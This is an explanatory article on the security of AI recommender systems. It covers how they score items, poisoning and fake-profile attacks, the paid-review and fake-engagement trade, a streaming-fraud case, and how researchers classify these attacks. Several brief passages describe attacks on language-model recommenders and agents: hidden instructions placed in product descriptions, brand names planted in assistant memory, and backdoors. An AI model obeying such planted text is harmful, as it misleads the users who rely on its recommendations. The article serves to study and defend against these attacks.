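# Security of AI recommender systems: attacks, attack surfaces and design principles

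## How recommender systems work and where they can be attacked

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks items, such as products, films, songs, posts, jobs or news stories, by predicting what a user will want. Shops, streaming services and social networks rely heavily on these systems. *Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites an older McKinsey estimate that recommendations account for 35% of what customers buy on Amazon and 75% of what users watch on Netflix.

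Most recommenders learn from behaviour. Each recorded action a user takes on an item, such as a click, purchase, play or rating, is an interaction, and an account's interactions form its profile. Collaborative filtering, the technique behind most of the systems in this literature, predicts a user's preferences from the behaviour of other users. Content-based filtering uses descriptions of the items instead. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) gives the example of Pandora, an internet radio service that relied on trained analysts to score each song on hundreds of musical characteristics. Large services usually combine the two techniques.

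Nearly all the behavioural data comes from people the operator doesn't know. A shop has to let customers leave a record of what they like in order to learn from it, but some account holders are sellers who have an incentive to leave misleading records that promote their own products.

### One recommendation, step by step

A platform first collects explicit feedback, such as star ratings, and implicit feedback, such as purchases, browsing, searches and even mouse movements. It also stores item content, such as titles, descriptions, images and reviews. Outsiders supply almost all of this data. Anyone who can open an account can generate interactions, and anyone who can list a product or publish a post can add content. Some kinds of data are harder to fake than others. In *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, Burke, Mobasher and colleagues (2005) point out that if a site only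 tracks how people browse, an attacker can't submit ratings for its pages directly and must instead use a software agent to browse the site in a planned way, which they considered well within reach even then.

The platform then trains a model on the data. Outsiders normally have no direct access to this step and can influence it only through the data they contributed earlier. They can often learn a good deal about it, however, since many sites display the average rating of every item. The social network X has disclosed much more. PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) that the company had put the ranking code for its For You feed on GitHub in January 2026. In May, X (2026) added a pipeline that anyone can run, together with pre-trained model files. Even if those files don't match the model in production, a would-be manipulator can now read how the feed works and experiment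 on a copy.

When a user opens the app, the system has to choose from a catalogue too large to score carefully in full, so retrieval first picks a manageable set of candidates and ranking then puts them in order. X's For You feed combines posts from accounts the user follows with posts from elsewhere. For posts from elsewhere, X uses one model to find relevant candidates among millions of items and another to order a smaller set by predicted engagement. An attacker's item has to get through both stages, because ranking only considers items that retrieval has picked. Outsiders can query the system by opening an account, behaving in a chosen way and looking at the list it returns. Each list reveals a little about the model and, under collaborative filtering, about the other users whose behaviour shaped the list.

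Finally, the user responds by clicking, buying, rating or scrolling past, and the response goes into the next round of training data. This loop can amplify an attack. *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) cites an earlier experiment by Cosley and colleagues in which people tended to shift their ratings towards the system's predictions, whether or not those were accurate. It is unclear whether people's opinions changed or only the ratings they gave, but the effect on the system is the same. A promotion that works for a while can also attract genuine interactions, which stay in the data after the platform has deleted the fake accounts.

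### How the system computes a score

Neighbourhood methods are the oldest form of collaborative filtering and the easiest to attack on paper. To predict how user $u$ will rate item $i$, the user-based version looks for the people most similar to $u$ who have rated $i$, and averages their opinions:

$$p_{u,i} = \bar r_u + \frac{\sum_v w_{u,v}\,(r_{v,i} - \bar r_v)}{\sum_v |w_{u,v}|}$$

Here $\bar r_u$ is the user's average rating, $r_{v,i}$ is neighbour $v$'s rating of the item, and $w_{u,v}$ is the similarity between the two users, usually the correlation between their ratings. Subtracting each neighbour's average $\bar r_v$ corrects for people who give everything five stars. Lam and Riedl used the 20 nearest neighbours.

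Burke and colleagues give a toy example of an attack. Alice has rated four books on a scale from 0 to 1. Her closest match among seven genuine users has a correlation of 0.97 with her and gave a sixth book 0.0, so the system would not recommend it. The book's author, Eve, then adds five profiles that copy the tastes of existing readers and give her book 1.0. One of them matches Alice perfectly and becomes her nearest neighbour. The attack still works if the system averages the three closest neighbours' ratings, weighted by similarity, because that average rises from about 0.11 to about 0.67.

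The item-based version compares items instead of people. It predicts a rating from the user's own ratings $r_{u,j}$ of similar items $j$, where $s_{i,j}$ measures how alike the ratings of the two items are:

$$p_{u,i} = \frac{\sum_j s_{i,j}\, r_{u,j}}{\sum_j |s_{i,j}|}$$

This gives an attacker less control. As Burke and colleagues observe, Eve can invent a whole user, but she can only add to an item's existing ratings.

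Matrix factorisation replaces these comparisons with a trained model. Every user $u$ gets a vector $p_u$ and every item $i$ a vector $q_i$, typically with 20 to 100 numbers each, and the predicted rating is their product:

$$\hat r_{ui} = q_i^{\top} p_u$$

One coordinate might turn out to measure how serious a film is, another how much action it has; many have no obvious meaning. Training chooses the vectors that minimise the squared error on the known ratings $\mathcal{K}$, plus a penalty that keeps the numbers small so that the model doesn't merely memorise:

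$$\min_{q,p} \sum_{(u,i)\in\mathcal{K}} \left(r_{ui} - q_i^{\top} p_u\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\lVert q_i\rVert^2 + \lVert p_u\rVert^2\right)$$

A common way to learn the user vectors $p_u$ and item vectors $q_i$ is to go through the ratings one at a time and adjust the vectors after each. If $e_{ui}$ is the prediction error and $\gamma$ the step size, the item vector changes by $\gamma(e_{ui}\,p_u - \lambda q_i)$. Apart from the penalty term $\lambda q_i$, this moves an item towards any user who rated it higher than the model predicted. An attacker can exploit this with a fake profile. The profile's ordinary-looking ratings place its vector near the real users whom the attacker wants to reach, and its top rating for the target item (the item whose ranking the attacker wants to change) pulls that item towards them. This raises those users' predicted scores for the item without any change to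 their accounts.

Practical versions add a term for each item's general popularity, and a run of top ratings also raises this term for every user. Koren and colleagues mention adversarial users who tilt ratings as one reason to give some observations less weight in the loss, but this helps only if the platform has some idea which observations to distrust.

Graph-based recommenders treat users and items as points in a network and interactions as the links between them. The model computes each point's vector by averaging the vectors of its neighbours, then repeats the averaging two or three times, so information travels from a user to an item, then to that item's other users, then to the items they liked. A fake account that links an obscure product to a bestseller is therefore two steps from everyone who bought the bestseller. Most designs divide each link's weight by the number of links at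 both ends, which reduces the fake account's influence but doesn't remove it.

An LLM recommender uses a large language model to read text about users and items and to produce or rank the recommendations. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from a more cautious design, in which a language model only turns descriptions into features for a conventional recommender. The paper lists ByteDance, Kuaishou and Amazon among the companies with language-model recommenders in use. With either design, a seller who could previously influence the ranking only by attracting or faking interactions can try to do it by editing the wording of a product description. The order in which the candidates appear in the model's input can also change the result, which has no counterpart in the formulas above.

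Recommender agents add memory and tools. An agent takes a request in plain language, looks up what it has stored about the user, calls a search engine or a shop's database, and may revise its choice several times before it answers. Outsiders can write to the pages it reads. If the agent stores content from one of those pages in its memory, that content can bias recommendations long after the page is gone.

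### Describing an attack

Computer security traditionally protects integrity, availability and confidentiality, and all three apply to recommender systems with some adjustment. Integrity means that the recommendations reflect what real users do and what the items really are. Availability means that the service remains usable, which requires more than a running server. Lam and Riedl describe an attacker who ruins recommendations across the board so that people lose trust and leave, perhaps for a competitor. Confidentiality covers users' interactions and the model itself, which an outsider may be able to copy by sending many queries and training a substitute on the answers. Most of the research concerns attacks on integrity, which either promote a target item in other users' recommendations or demote it. Older papers call these "push" and "nuke" attacks.

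A claim that a system is secure or broken means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Lam and Riedl use a fairly modest one, in which the attacker wants to promote or demote 22 chosen films, can look up average ratings but not individual ones, and can create between 25 and 100 accounts on a system with 7,463 users.

The timing of an attack also matters. Poisoning changes the data a model learns from. It takes effect once the platform trains on that data and lasts until someone finds the data and retrains without it. Inference-time manipulation changes the input an already trained model uses to make a recommendation, such as a product description, and stops working once the original input is restored. The distinction is not always clear. Neighbourhood methods have no separate training stage, so a fake profile can affect recommendations as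 soon as it enters the database. An agent's memory accumulates during use but persists like training data.

Attack size is the number of fake profiles as a share of genuine ones. Lam and Riedl's attacks ranged from 0.3% to 1.3%. One percent is about nine accounts on a popular research dataset with 943 users, but a million on a platform with a hundred million. But an attacker doesn't have to outnumber the whole user base. Six of the 22 target films had fewer than 20 ratings each, so even the smallest attack outnumbered everybody who had rated them.

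The usual measure of an attack's success is the hit ratio, the share of users whose top-$K$ recommendations contain the target item. Early researchers measured how far the predicted rating moved, which can mislead. In one of Lam and Riedl's experiments with the item-based method, 100 crude fake profiles moved the target films' predicted ratings by 0.07 of a star on average, but the number of target films in users' top-40 lists rose by 229%. They chose 40 because half of all recommendation searches on their film site ended within the first 40 titles. Relative increases can also exaggerate an attack's effect. After this attack, the average list still contained less than one of the 22 target films.

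### An attacker who looks like a customer

Researchers began to study the security of recommender systems a decade after the first collaborative filters appeared. O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2002), in *Promoting Recommendations*, criticised researchers for comparing algorithms on accuracy and leaving out robustness, the ability to predict well from noisy data. They argued that robustness should be judged with malicious users in mind. O'Mahony, Hurley and colleagues (2004), in *Collaborative Recommendation*, divided robustness into accuracy and stability. Lam and Riedl, who worked in the group that ran the MovieLens recommender, then tested how attacks affect the recommendation lists that users see. Mobasher and colleagues (2007), in *Toward Trustworthy Recommender Systems*, explained more generally that a system that adapts to the public is open to people who want it to adapt in their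 favour, and that the operator can't readily tell them from ordinary users.

Recommender systems are awkward to protect with conventional security because, as Burke and colleagues note, they are designed to let strangers change their behaviour. If a stranger could do that to a bank's software, engineers would look for the flaw that allowed it. Someone attacking a recommender needs no stolen password or malformed input. A five-star rating that someone was paid to post has the same form as one from a delighted customer. These attacks are probably most similar not to hacking in the usual sense but to search-engine spam, where page owners stuff their pages with misleading keywords.

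The platform can't simply reject unusual profiles, because honest users can have unusual tastes. In 2008, video-game players gave *Spore* terrible ratings on Amazon to protest its copy protection. This distorted the data much as a demotion attack would, but the players were presumably real people with a real grievance. Standard health checks don't help much either. In Lam and Riedl's most successful promotion, the average number of target films in a user's top-40 list rose from 0.57 to about 11, while the system's mean prediction error rose by only 0.019 of a star. An operator who watched only overall accuracy would have had little reason to investigate. Making it harder to open accounts or leave ratings makes attacks harder, but it also drives away honest users whose data the system needs.

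### What "trustworthy" adds to "secure"

A recommender that is secure against attack can still treat people badly. Wang, Cui and colleagues give the example of a language model that suggests romance films to women and science fiction to men because it learned the stereotype in training. Researchers use "trustworthy" for a wider standard than security. Wang, Zhang and colleagues include robustness to attack and privacy in it, along with fairness, transparency, explanations that users can understand, and responsibility for harm, such as keeping addictive games away from children. In a newer survey, Wang, Cui and colleagues add factual accuracy and user control over the recommendations. Security and fairness overlap, since an attacker may try to make a system serve one group of users worse than another.

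Wang, Zhang and colleagues extend the standard to users, items and item providers as well as the software. They would authorise only trustworthy users, meaning people whose behaviour reflects genuine preferences. This aim is reasonable, but it depends on knowing how to recognise such people, which is the question Mobasher and colleagues raised. Some of the other aims conflict directly with security. For example, because X has published its code, users and regulators can see how the feed ranks posts, but so can anyone who wants to manipulate it.

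## Who manipulates recommendations, and what they gain

Most of the well-documented manipulation outside the laboratory is commercial, and much of it takes little technical skill. A seller who wants a product to rank higher can pay strangers to buy and praise it. Political cases get more attention, but it is much harder to establish who was behind them and whether they worked.

### The trade in fake reviews

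For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. Between October 2019 and June 2020, the assistants found about 1,500 products whose sellers were soliciting fake reviews. A Facebook search for "Amazon Review" was enough to find the groups. In 2020 the researchers counted about 23 groups on an average day, each with some 16,000 members and 568 new requests a day, though many people probably belonged to several. Facebook periodically deleted groups, but they quickly re-emerged.

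To avoid detection, the seller sends the reviewer a photo and some search words instead of a link to the product. The reviewer finds the product on Amazon, buys it at full price, waits about ten days and posts a detailed five-star review. The seller then refunds the price through PayPal. About 15% of the products also came with a cash commission, which averaged $6.24. The opinion is bought, but the account belongs to a real American shopper with a history of reviews, and Amazon labels the review a "Verified Purchase" because the shopper did buy the product. A recommender that learns from searches and purchases presumably takes in false data from the same transaction, although He and colleagues measured only ratings, sales and search positions.

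When the researchers first saw the sellers recruiting, their products averaged 4.4 stars, against 4.2 for competitors, though earlier campaigns may have helped. Only 17 of the 1,500 products were in their first week on Amazon. The sellers therefore weren't mainly trying to repair bad reputations or launch new products. Almost none of the products were from well-known brands.

In the weeks after a seller began recruiting paid reviewers, a product's average new rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars and the number of new reviews nearly doubled. The rating gain faded within two to four weeks, but the product's better position in Amazon's search results lasted more than four. Sales also rose, from around 16 units a week to roughly 20. This doesn't prove much by itself, because many sellers also cut prices and advertised more while buying reviews.

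In *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio got around this problem by using a sudden purge at Amazon, which deleted far more reviews than usual in mid-March 2020. Sellers who had started recruiting reviewers just before or during the purge got little benefit from the reviews they paid for, so their products made a good comparison group. Products whose sellers recruited at other times improved their sales rank by about 16% relative to that group. Sellers in both groups had paid people to buy their products, so the comparison should also remove most of the sales that came from reviewers placing orders.

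Fake reviews look much more like deception than advertising, although star ratings are an imperfect measure of harm to buyers. In a study by He and colleagues, products' average rating fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars within eight weeks after sellers stopped paying for fake reviews, while one-star reviews became much more common and sales dropped. Some economists have argued that fake reviews could be harmless, or even useful, because they help good products without reviews attract their first customers. They argue that sellers of good products gain more from fake reviews than sellers of bad ones, because satisfied buyers keep the ratings high afterwards. If that were usually the case, ratings should have held up after the sellers stopped paying, but even young products, which had the best reason to buy reviews, showed the same pattern of decline.

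*Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes a similar trade on Google Maps as well as Amazon in October 2026. Honest sellers who lose customers to cheats are tempted to buy reviews themselves. Osborne also asks whether platforms have a financial interest in letting the trade continue. Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has such an interest, and has made no finding against the company. An anti-monopoly group is likely to be suspicious of Amazon, but the possibility is real, because fake reviews that increase sales also increase the platform's commissions.

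### Followers, views and comments by the thousand

Fake social media engagement is far cheaper than an Amazon review. *Cost of fake engagement on social media isn't the issue* (Davison, 2026) reports prices that the security company Surfshark collected from sellers' advertisements. Surfshark has an interest in making online deception look alarming, and an advertised price doesn't guarantee delivery, but the price differences between signals are informative.

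| Fake signal | Lowest price per 1,000 | Highest price per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Views | $1.40 (TikTok) | $6.70 (YouTube) |
| Followers or subscribers | $14–20 (Facebook, TikTok, Instagram, X) | $78 (YouTube) |
| Shares | $17 (YouTube) | $68 (TikTok) |
| Comments | $93 (YouTube) | $287 (Facebook) |

According to Surfshark's security chief, Tomas Stamulis, views are cheap because bots can produce them without a trusted account, and they stay on the counter after the platform removes the bots. A comment needs original wording and disappears along with the account that posted it. Price is therefore a rough guide to how hard a platform has made it to fake a signal. A view on TikTok costs about a seventh of a cent, so a recommender that gives views a lot of weight is relying on a signal that is cheap to fake.

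Fake accounts can also pose as popular creators. Edwards (2026), in *Temu axed its $1 billion network of fake accounts on Meta*, reported that the shopping company Temu had spent nearly $1 billion on advertisements featuring influencers on Facebook and Instagram. Online Risk Labs, a Czech research group, judged that about 73 of the 100 accounts carrying the most Temu advertisements were probably fake. One of them had 183,000 Instagram followers. Days after *Fortune* exposed the network, 90 of the 100 accounts had no Temu advertising. The case shows that accounts that look fake to outside researchers can operate on a very large scale without the platform stopping them. Paid advertising is not itself an attack on a recommender, though, because the platform shows the advertisement for money and hasn't mistaken it for something users like.

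### Michael Smith's bots

The best-documented case of fake listening is that of Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), describes his method and quotes many of his emails. Smith bought email addresses in bulk, paid people to register streaming accounts with them, and ran the accounts on rented cloud computers that played his own songs all day. In October 2017 he had 1,040 bot accounts and calculated that each could play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 plays. At half a cent per play, this came to $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) reports that the bots produced 80.9 million plays in one month of 2023, about four times the 2017 rate.

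Smith spread his bots' plays over a huge catalogue because a billion plays of one track would have attracted attention. In 2018 he wrote to his partners that "we need a TON of content with small amounts of Streams". From then on, the head of an AI music company supplied him with thousands of generated songs a week, which he attributed to invented artists such as "Calm Baseball". He also sent the bots' traffic through different private networks and paid for accounts with debit cards in dozens of false names.

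The money came from other musicians, because streaming services generally divide a pool of revenue according to plays, so every fake play reduces what everyone else receives. Smith wanted royalties and didn't need to influence other people's recommendations, unlike an attacker promoting a target item. But the false plays still enter the listening data that a music recommender would learn from, and someone with the same bots could have concentrated them on one song to promote it.

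A distributor questioned one of Smith's songs in March 2018 and had received "multiple reports of streaming abuse" by October. But Smith denied everything, and the Mechanical Licensing Collective, which pays songwriters their streaming royalties, didn't halt his payments until 2023. The indictment alleged that he took more than $10 million. He pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to give up about $8 million. On 6 October he was sentenced to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Cooke (2026) reported in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* that prosecutors had wanted closer to four years and that this was the first US conviction for streaming fraud.

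### When an attack pays

Whether to buy a fake review is a fairly ordinary business decision. He and colleagues calculated how many extra genuine sales one review has to bring in to cover its cost. Let $\lambda$ be the seller's profit margin before fees, as a share of the price, $\tau$ the sales tax rate, $f$ PayPal's fee and $c$ Amazon's commission. If the seller pays no cash bonus, the break-even number of sales is

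$$Q = \frac{1-\lambda+\tau+f+c}{\lambda-c}$$

The numerator is the seller's loss on the review, which is the cost of making the product plus tax and fees. The denominator is the profit on one genuine sale. Both are shares of the price, so the price cancels.

Fake reviews are most attractive to sellers of cheaply made goods at high markups. Two hypothetical products both sell for $25, with an 8% commission, but one costs $15 to make and the other, which is better made, costs $20. A fake review costs the first seller about $19, and each genuine sale earns $8, so 2.4 extra sales cover the cost. The second seller spends about $24 per review and earns $3 per sale, so needs 8.1 extra sales. The one-star reviews that arrived later fit this pattern. Attacking a competitor is less attractive because the attacker has to pay the full price of the rival's product, and any customers who are put off may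 go to a third seller. This may be why the researchers saw a large market for promotion and expected little demotion.

Buying reviews may not be profitable for every seller. He and colleagues observed an average rise of four sales a week, which would earn the first seller $32, less than the cost of two reviews. To make a campaign worthwhile, a seller needs a bigger margin or a lasting improvement in search position. The researchers think many imported products have such margins and need only about one extra sale per review to break even.

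More generally, an attack pays if

$$g\,m\,T > n\,k + L$$

where $g$ is the number of extra sales a week that the higher rank brings, $m$ the profit on each, $T$ the number of weeks before the platform reverses the gain, $n$ the number of fake signals, $k$ the cost of each, and $L$ the expected loss from punishment. The same reasoning applies to newer methods, such as planting a company's name in the memory of AI assistants.

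A platform can increase $k$ by giving weight to signals that are expensive to fake, and it can also reduce $T$. Amazon eventually deleted roughly half the reviews of the products in the study, and the deletions seemed well targeted. But they came more than 100 days late on average, while the typical recruiting campaign lasted six days, so the sellers had already benefited by then.

Smith's calculation was simpler, because he earned money directly from the fake plays and needed no real listeners. He estimated that each account earned over $3 a day, far more than a subscription costs. He spent at least $1.3 million on debit cards for his accounts between 2020 and 2023, and boasted in 2024 of $12 million in royalties since 2019. He also had to pay for computers and songs and give his partners a share, but his profit margin was clearly large. $L$ must have looked small too. Industry groups told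 the court that people commit this kind of fraud partly because they see little legal risk in it, and fake reviews have flourished on Amazon even though US law already forbids them.

### Romania's 2024 presidential election

In politics, the right-hand side of that inequality is often easy to estimate, but the left-hand side is nearly impossible to estimate. Călin Georgescu, an independent candidate, won the first round of Romania's presidential election in November 2024. On 6 December the constitutional court annulled the result, relying partly on intelligence findings about Russian influence operations (Albert, 2024, *TikTok and the Romanian elections*). The news site VSquare reported that declassified intelligence files described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became much more active two weeks before the vote. Each used its own internet address so that the accounts wouldn't look like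 a single network. Another 797 accounts dated from 2016 and had done very little until 11 November 2024. The organisers coordinated mainly through Telegram channels.

TikTok later confirmed part of this. Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) reports that TikTok disclosed 27,217 accounts, run through a fake-engagement provider, that posted comments in bulk to promote Georgescu and the AUR party. The number is close to the intelligence services' figure, but they may not be the same accounts. TikTok dated the network to December 2024, after the first round, though this could be when the company acted against it. At Surfshark's 2026 price for TikTok comments, one comment from each account would cost about $3,800.

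Anyone can hire a commercial provider, so the network's existence doesn't reveal who paid for it. *US report accuses European Commission of interference in 2024 Romanian elections* (Ernst, 2026) reported that the US House Judiciary Committee disputed the claim of Russian involvement, using evidence from TikTok to argue that the European Union had interfered instead. Neither the committee nor TikTok is neutral. The committee's report accuses Europe of a decade-long campaign of censorship, and TikTok is defending itself against a European investigation.

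That investigation opened in December 2024 and might settle some of these questions, but it hasn't yet. DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) reports that the European Commission was still requesting evidence from TikTok in October 2026. The Commission's preliminary finding against TikTok's feed (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*) concerns users drawn into "rabbit holes" of similar content, not the election. There is good evidence that somebody used fake accounts to promote Georgescu. It is not known whether the comments led TikTok's recommender to show his videos to more people, or whether this changed any votes.

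### What removal counts measure

TikTok regularly publishes how many fake accounts it removes. Khusoko (2026) reports more than 86 million removals in the first quarter of 2026. For the previous quarter, BOL News' *TikTok updates users on policy enforcement in Q4 2025 results* reports 143.8 million, while Communicate's *TikTok removes 11.7 million violative videos across MENA in Q4 2025* reports 147.7 million. On either figure, removals fell by about 40% in three months. The drop could mean that spammers created fewer accounts or that TikTok caught a smaller share of them. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* says TikTok also reported removing more fake likes and followers in late 2025, but gives no number.

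These totals measure enforcement and are a poor guide to influence. Antipov (2026), in *Миллион забаненных ботов в день, а толку ноль*, points out that a covert network from Kazakhstan that TikTok removed had just six accounts and nearly 493,000 followers. Six accounts make no visible difference to a count of 86 million, most of which could be crude spam that nobody saw. To judge influence, Antipov would rather know how many people a network reached before TikTok found it, how long it took to find, and whether the operators came back.

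None of these figures include undetected manipulation. He and colleagues partly avoided this problem by watching sellers recruit reviewers instead of relying on what Amazon caught. But they could observe only the groups they found by searching Facebook, and they acknowledge that well-known brands may buy reviews through more private channels.

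## How the research classifies attacks

A defence that stops one kind of attack may do nothing against another. Deleting suspicious accounts removes some fake reviews, for example, but it doesn't stop a seller from hiding an instruction to an AI assistant in a product description. Researchers have been classifying attacks on recommenders for about twenty years without agreeing on a scheme. Most taxonomies combine some of the same five questions: what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows, how much the attacker can do, when the attack takes effect, and where it enters the system.

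### Five questions about an attack

| Question | Answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Promote an item | A seller pays for five-star reviews of her own product |
| | Demote an item | An author uses fake accounts to give a rival's book one star |
| | Degrade the service | A competing platform floods a film site with random ratings |
| | Widen unfairness | Fake profiles make job recommendations worse for women than for men |
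| | Extract data | A stranger works out from a shop's recommendations what a customer bought |
| | Copy the model | A start-up sends a service thousands of queries and trains a substitute on the answers |
| Knowledge | Full | A former employee has the model and its training data |
| | Partial | An attacker can look up every film's average rating |
| | Almost none (a black-box attack) | An attacker sees only the recommendations |
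| Capability | Observe or query | A rival opens one account and studies the lists it gets |
| | Write a little | A seller edits a single product listing |
| | Write on a large scale | A fraudster runs a thousand accounts |
| | Alter the training | A participant in shared training sends the server false model updates |
| Timing | Before training (poisoning) | Bots play a song for weeks before the service retrains its model |
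| | During recommendation (inference-time manipulation) | A seller rewords a description that the finished model reads |
| | After recommendation | A snooper collects lists and changes nothing |
| Point of entry | User behaviour | Fake accounts click on a news story |
| | Item content | A seller doctors a product photo |
| | Assistant memory | A web page gets an assistant to remember a brand as trustworthy |
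| | Distributed training | A hacked phone corrupts a model that trains on users' phones |
| | The recommendations themselves | A list gives away what a similar user bought |

Attackers often have more than one goal. Burke and colleagues proposed a measure that allows for this. Let $k$ range over the possible recommendation outcomes, let $w_k$ be what each is worth to the attacker, and let $P(k)$ be its probability. The system's expected value to the attacker is

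$$E(u) = \sum_{k} w_k\,P(k)$$

and the payoff of an attack is the amount by which it raises this sum. If an outcome is worth 1 when the target item is in a user's list and 0 otherwise, the payoff is roughly the change in the hit ratio. An author who wants her romance novel to appear without its competitors can give a lower value to lists that contain both. The measure doesn't suit the theft of data or models, because the thief cares about what the lists reveal and not about which items are in them.

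### What the surveys cover

The early work was about fake profiles. *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* deals only with attackers who inject biased profiles into collaborative filtering. Williams (2006), in *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems*, describes attacks by their intent, the pattern of ratings in each profile, the number of ratings per profile and the number of profiles. It makes sense to count ratings and profiles separately, because adding a rating takes little effort but makes a profile easier to spot, since no real user could have read every published book. Adding a profile takes more effort, at least on a site that makes people register by hand. Williams lists vandalism as a possible intent but assumes that attackers have an economic motive. The scheme is useful for detecting fake raters, but it leaves out privacy. It also leaves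 out false item content, even though Burke and colleagues had already pointed out that content-based recommenders are vulnerable to it.

In *A survey on Adversarial Recommender Systems*, Deldjoo, Di Noia and Merra (2020) draw on adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs designed to make models fail. They classify attacks by whether they occur during training or target a finished model, whether they aim for a particular error or any error, and which part of the system the attacker changes. Much of the survey is about using generative adversarial networks, pairs of models that train against each other, to build better recommenders rather than about security.

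The main table in Deldjoo and colleagues' survey covers 21 works on attack and defence. Seventeen concern accuracy, two privacy and two fairness. In 15 of the 21, the researchers disturb the vectors inside the model, for example by replacing a user's vector $p_u$ with $p_u + \delta$. Only two change user profiles. Disturbing the vectors is a reasonable stress test. In one experiment the survey cites, disturbances chosen to do damage lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by 21.2%, while random ones lowered it by 1.6%. But an outsider can't edit a platform's vectors, so such results are weak evidence about what a seller with fake accounts could achieve.

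Several surveys from 2024 returned to what outsiders can do. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems*, define poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\max_{F}\; A(\theta_F) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta_F = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L\big(f_\theta,\; G \cup F\big)$$

$G$ is the genuine data, $F$ the attacker's fake data, $f$ the recommender, $\theta$ its parameters and $\theta_F$ their values after training. The right-hand side is ordinary training, in which the platform minimises its error $L$ on the mixed data. The left-hand side is the attacker's search for the fake data that will make the trained model score highest on $A$, such as the target item's hit ratio. To solve the problem, the attacker trains a model, checks the result, adjusts the fake data and trains again. An attacker without access to the platform's model can do this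 on a surrogate, a model trained to stand in for it.

The survey's three categories correspond to different parts of this formula. "Component-specific" research studies a particular kind of data, recommender or training objective, so it varies $G$, $f$ or $L$. "Goal-driven" research varies $A$. "Capability-probing" research restricts what the attacker knows and how large $F$ can be. But every attack has a victim, a goal and limits, so the categories describe a paper's emphasis more than the kind of attack it contains. Wang, Gao and colleagues acknowledge the overlap.

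Later the same year, largely the same researchers published a different scheme in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which follows an attacker through four stages. The attacker first decides whether to degrade the whole service or manipulate particular items, then weighs up knowledge, budget and the risk of detection. Next, the attacker works out whether the victim trains its model centrally or on users' devices, and finally chooses between false data and false model updates. This scheme is an improvement because it describes an attack at every stage instead of fitting it into one category. For example, the earlier survey discusses CopyAttack, which copies real users' profiles from one service into another, under attacks on a particular type of input, whereas the later one cites it for the attacker's need to stay within a budget. The four-stage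 scheme can include both of these correct descriptions.

*Manipulating Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) defines more explicitly what counts as poisoning. It excludes attacks on finished models and "profile pollution", in which an attacker tampers with a real user's history, for example by exploiting a website flaw that lets one site send requests to another in a visitor's name. The paper's main contribution is to match more than 30 attacks with more than 40 countermeasures, including some that are likely to fail.

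Feng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Attacks and detections in recommender systems*, also set out to connect attacks with defences. They group attacks by target, by whether they threaten security and privacy, by the attacker's prior knowledge, and by whether they hit "other" kinds of recommender. These groups overlap, since a single attack has a target and also requires some level of knowledge. Their list of detection methods is more distinctive, because it includes methods for privacy attacks, which the poisoning surveys leave out, and forensic work on real-world data. Their criticism that existing defences rarely deal with real, unlabelled data is serious, because platforms don't know in advance which accounts are fake.

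Surveys of trustworthiness cover more ground but give less detail on attacks. *A Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2022) covers robustness alongside explainability, fairness, privacy and user control, and examines how each affects the others. For example, if a shop explains a recommendation by telling users which past actions would have to change for it to disappear, attackers can learn which actions to fake.

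Wang, Cui and colleagues identify 13 opportunities and 18 challenges that language models bring to trustworthy recommendation. Language models give attackers new methods: manipulating item text, planting backdoors (behaviour introduced during training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present) and attacking an agent's memory. They also strengthen older attacks by writing convincing reviews and simulating plausible users. The same models can help defenders spot fraudulent accounts and doctored descriptions.

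These surveys contain little about attackers who deliberately make recommendations worse for one group. The poisoning surveys cover attacks that degrade a service or promote or demote particular items. Wang, Cui and colleagues list fairness problems, such as stereotypes learned from training text and a bias toward popular items, but these arise without any attacker.

### The general security catalogues

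Security teams are more likely to use general catalogues of attacks on AI than surveys of recommenders. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the catalogue published by NIST, the US standards agency. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which is close to the five questions above. It divides goals into violations of availability, integrity and privacy, and adds misuse for generative AI. It therefore has entries for copying a model and for membership inference (working out whether someone's data was in the training set), which do not fit the poisoning surveys' classifications.

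The NIST catalogue has no entry for recommenders in its contents list or its index of attack types. Its closest label for both promoting a product and demoting a rival's is "targeted poisoning", though the two attacks have different victims and, as the market for fake reviews suggests, very different profits. Its list of violations has no heading for unfairness towards a group. The labels also don't reflect a basic feature of collaborative filtering, that one person's data changes what other people see. Deldjoo and colleagues observe that a prediction based on many users is harder to overturn than one that depends on a single input, but that an attack on one user can also spread to that user's neighbours.

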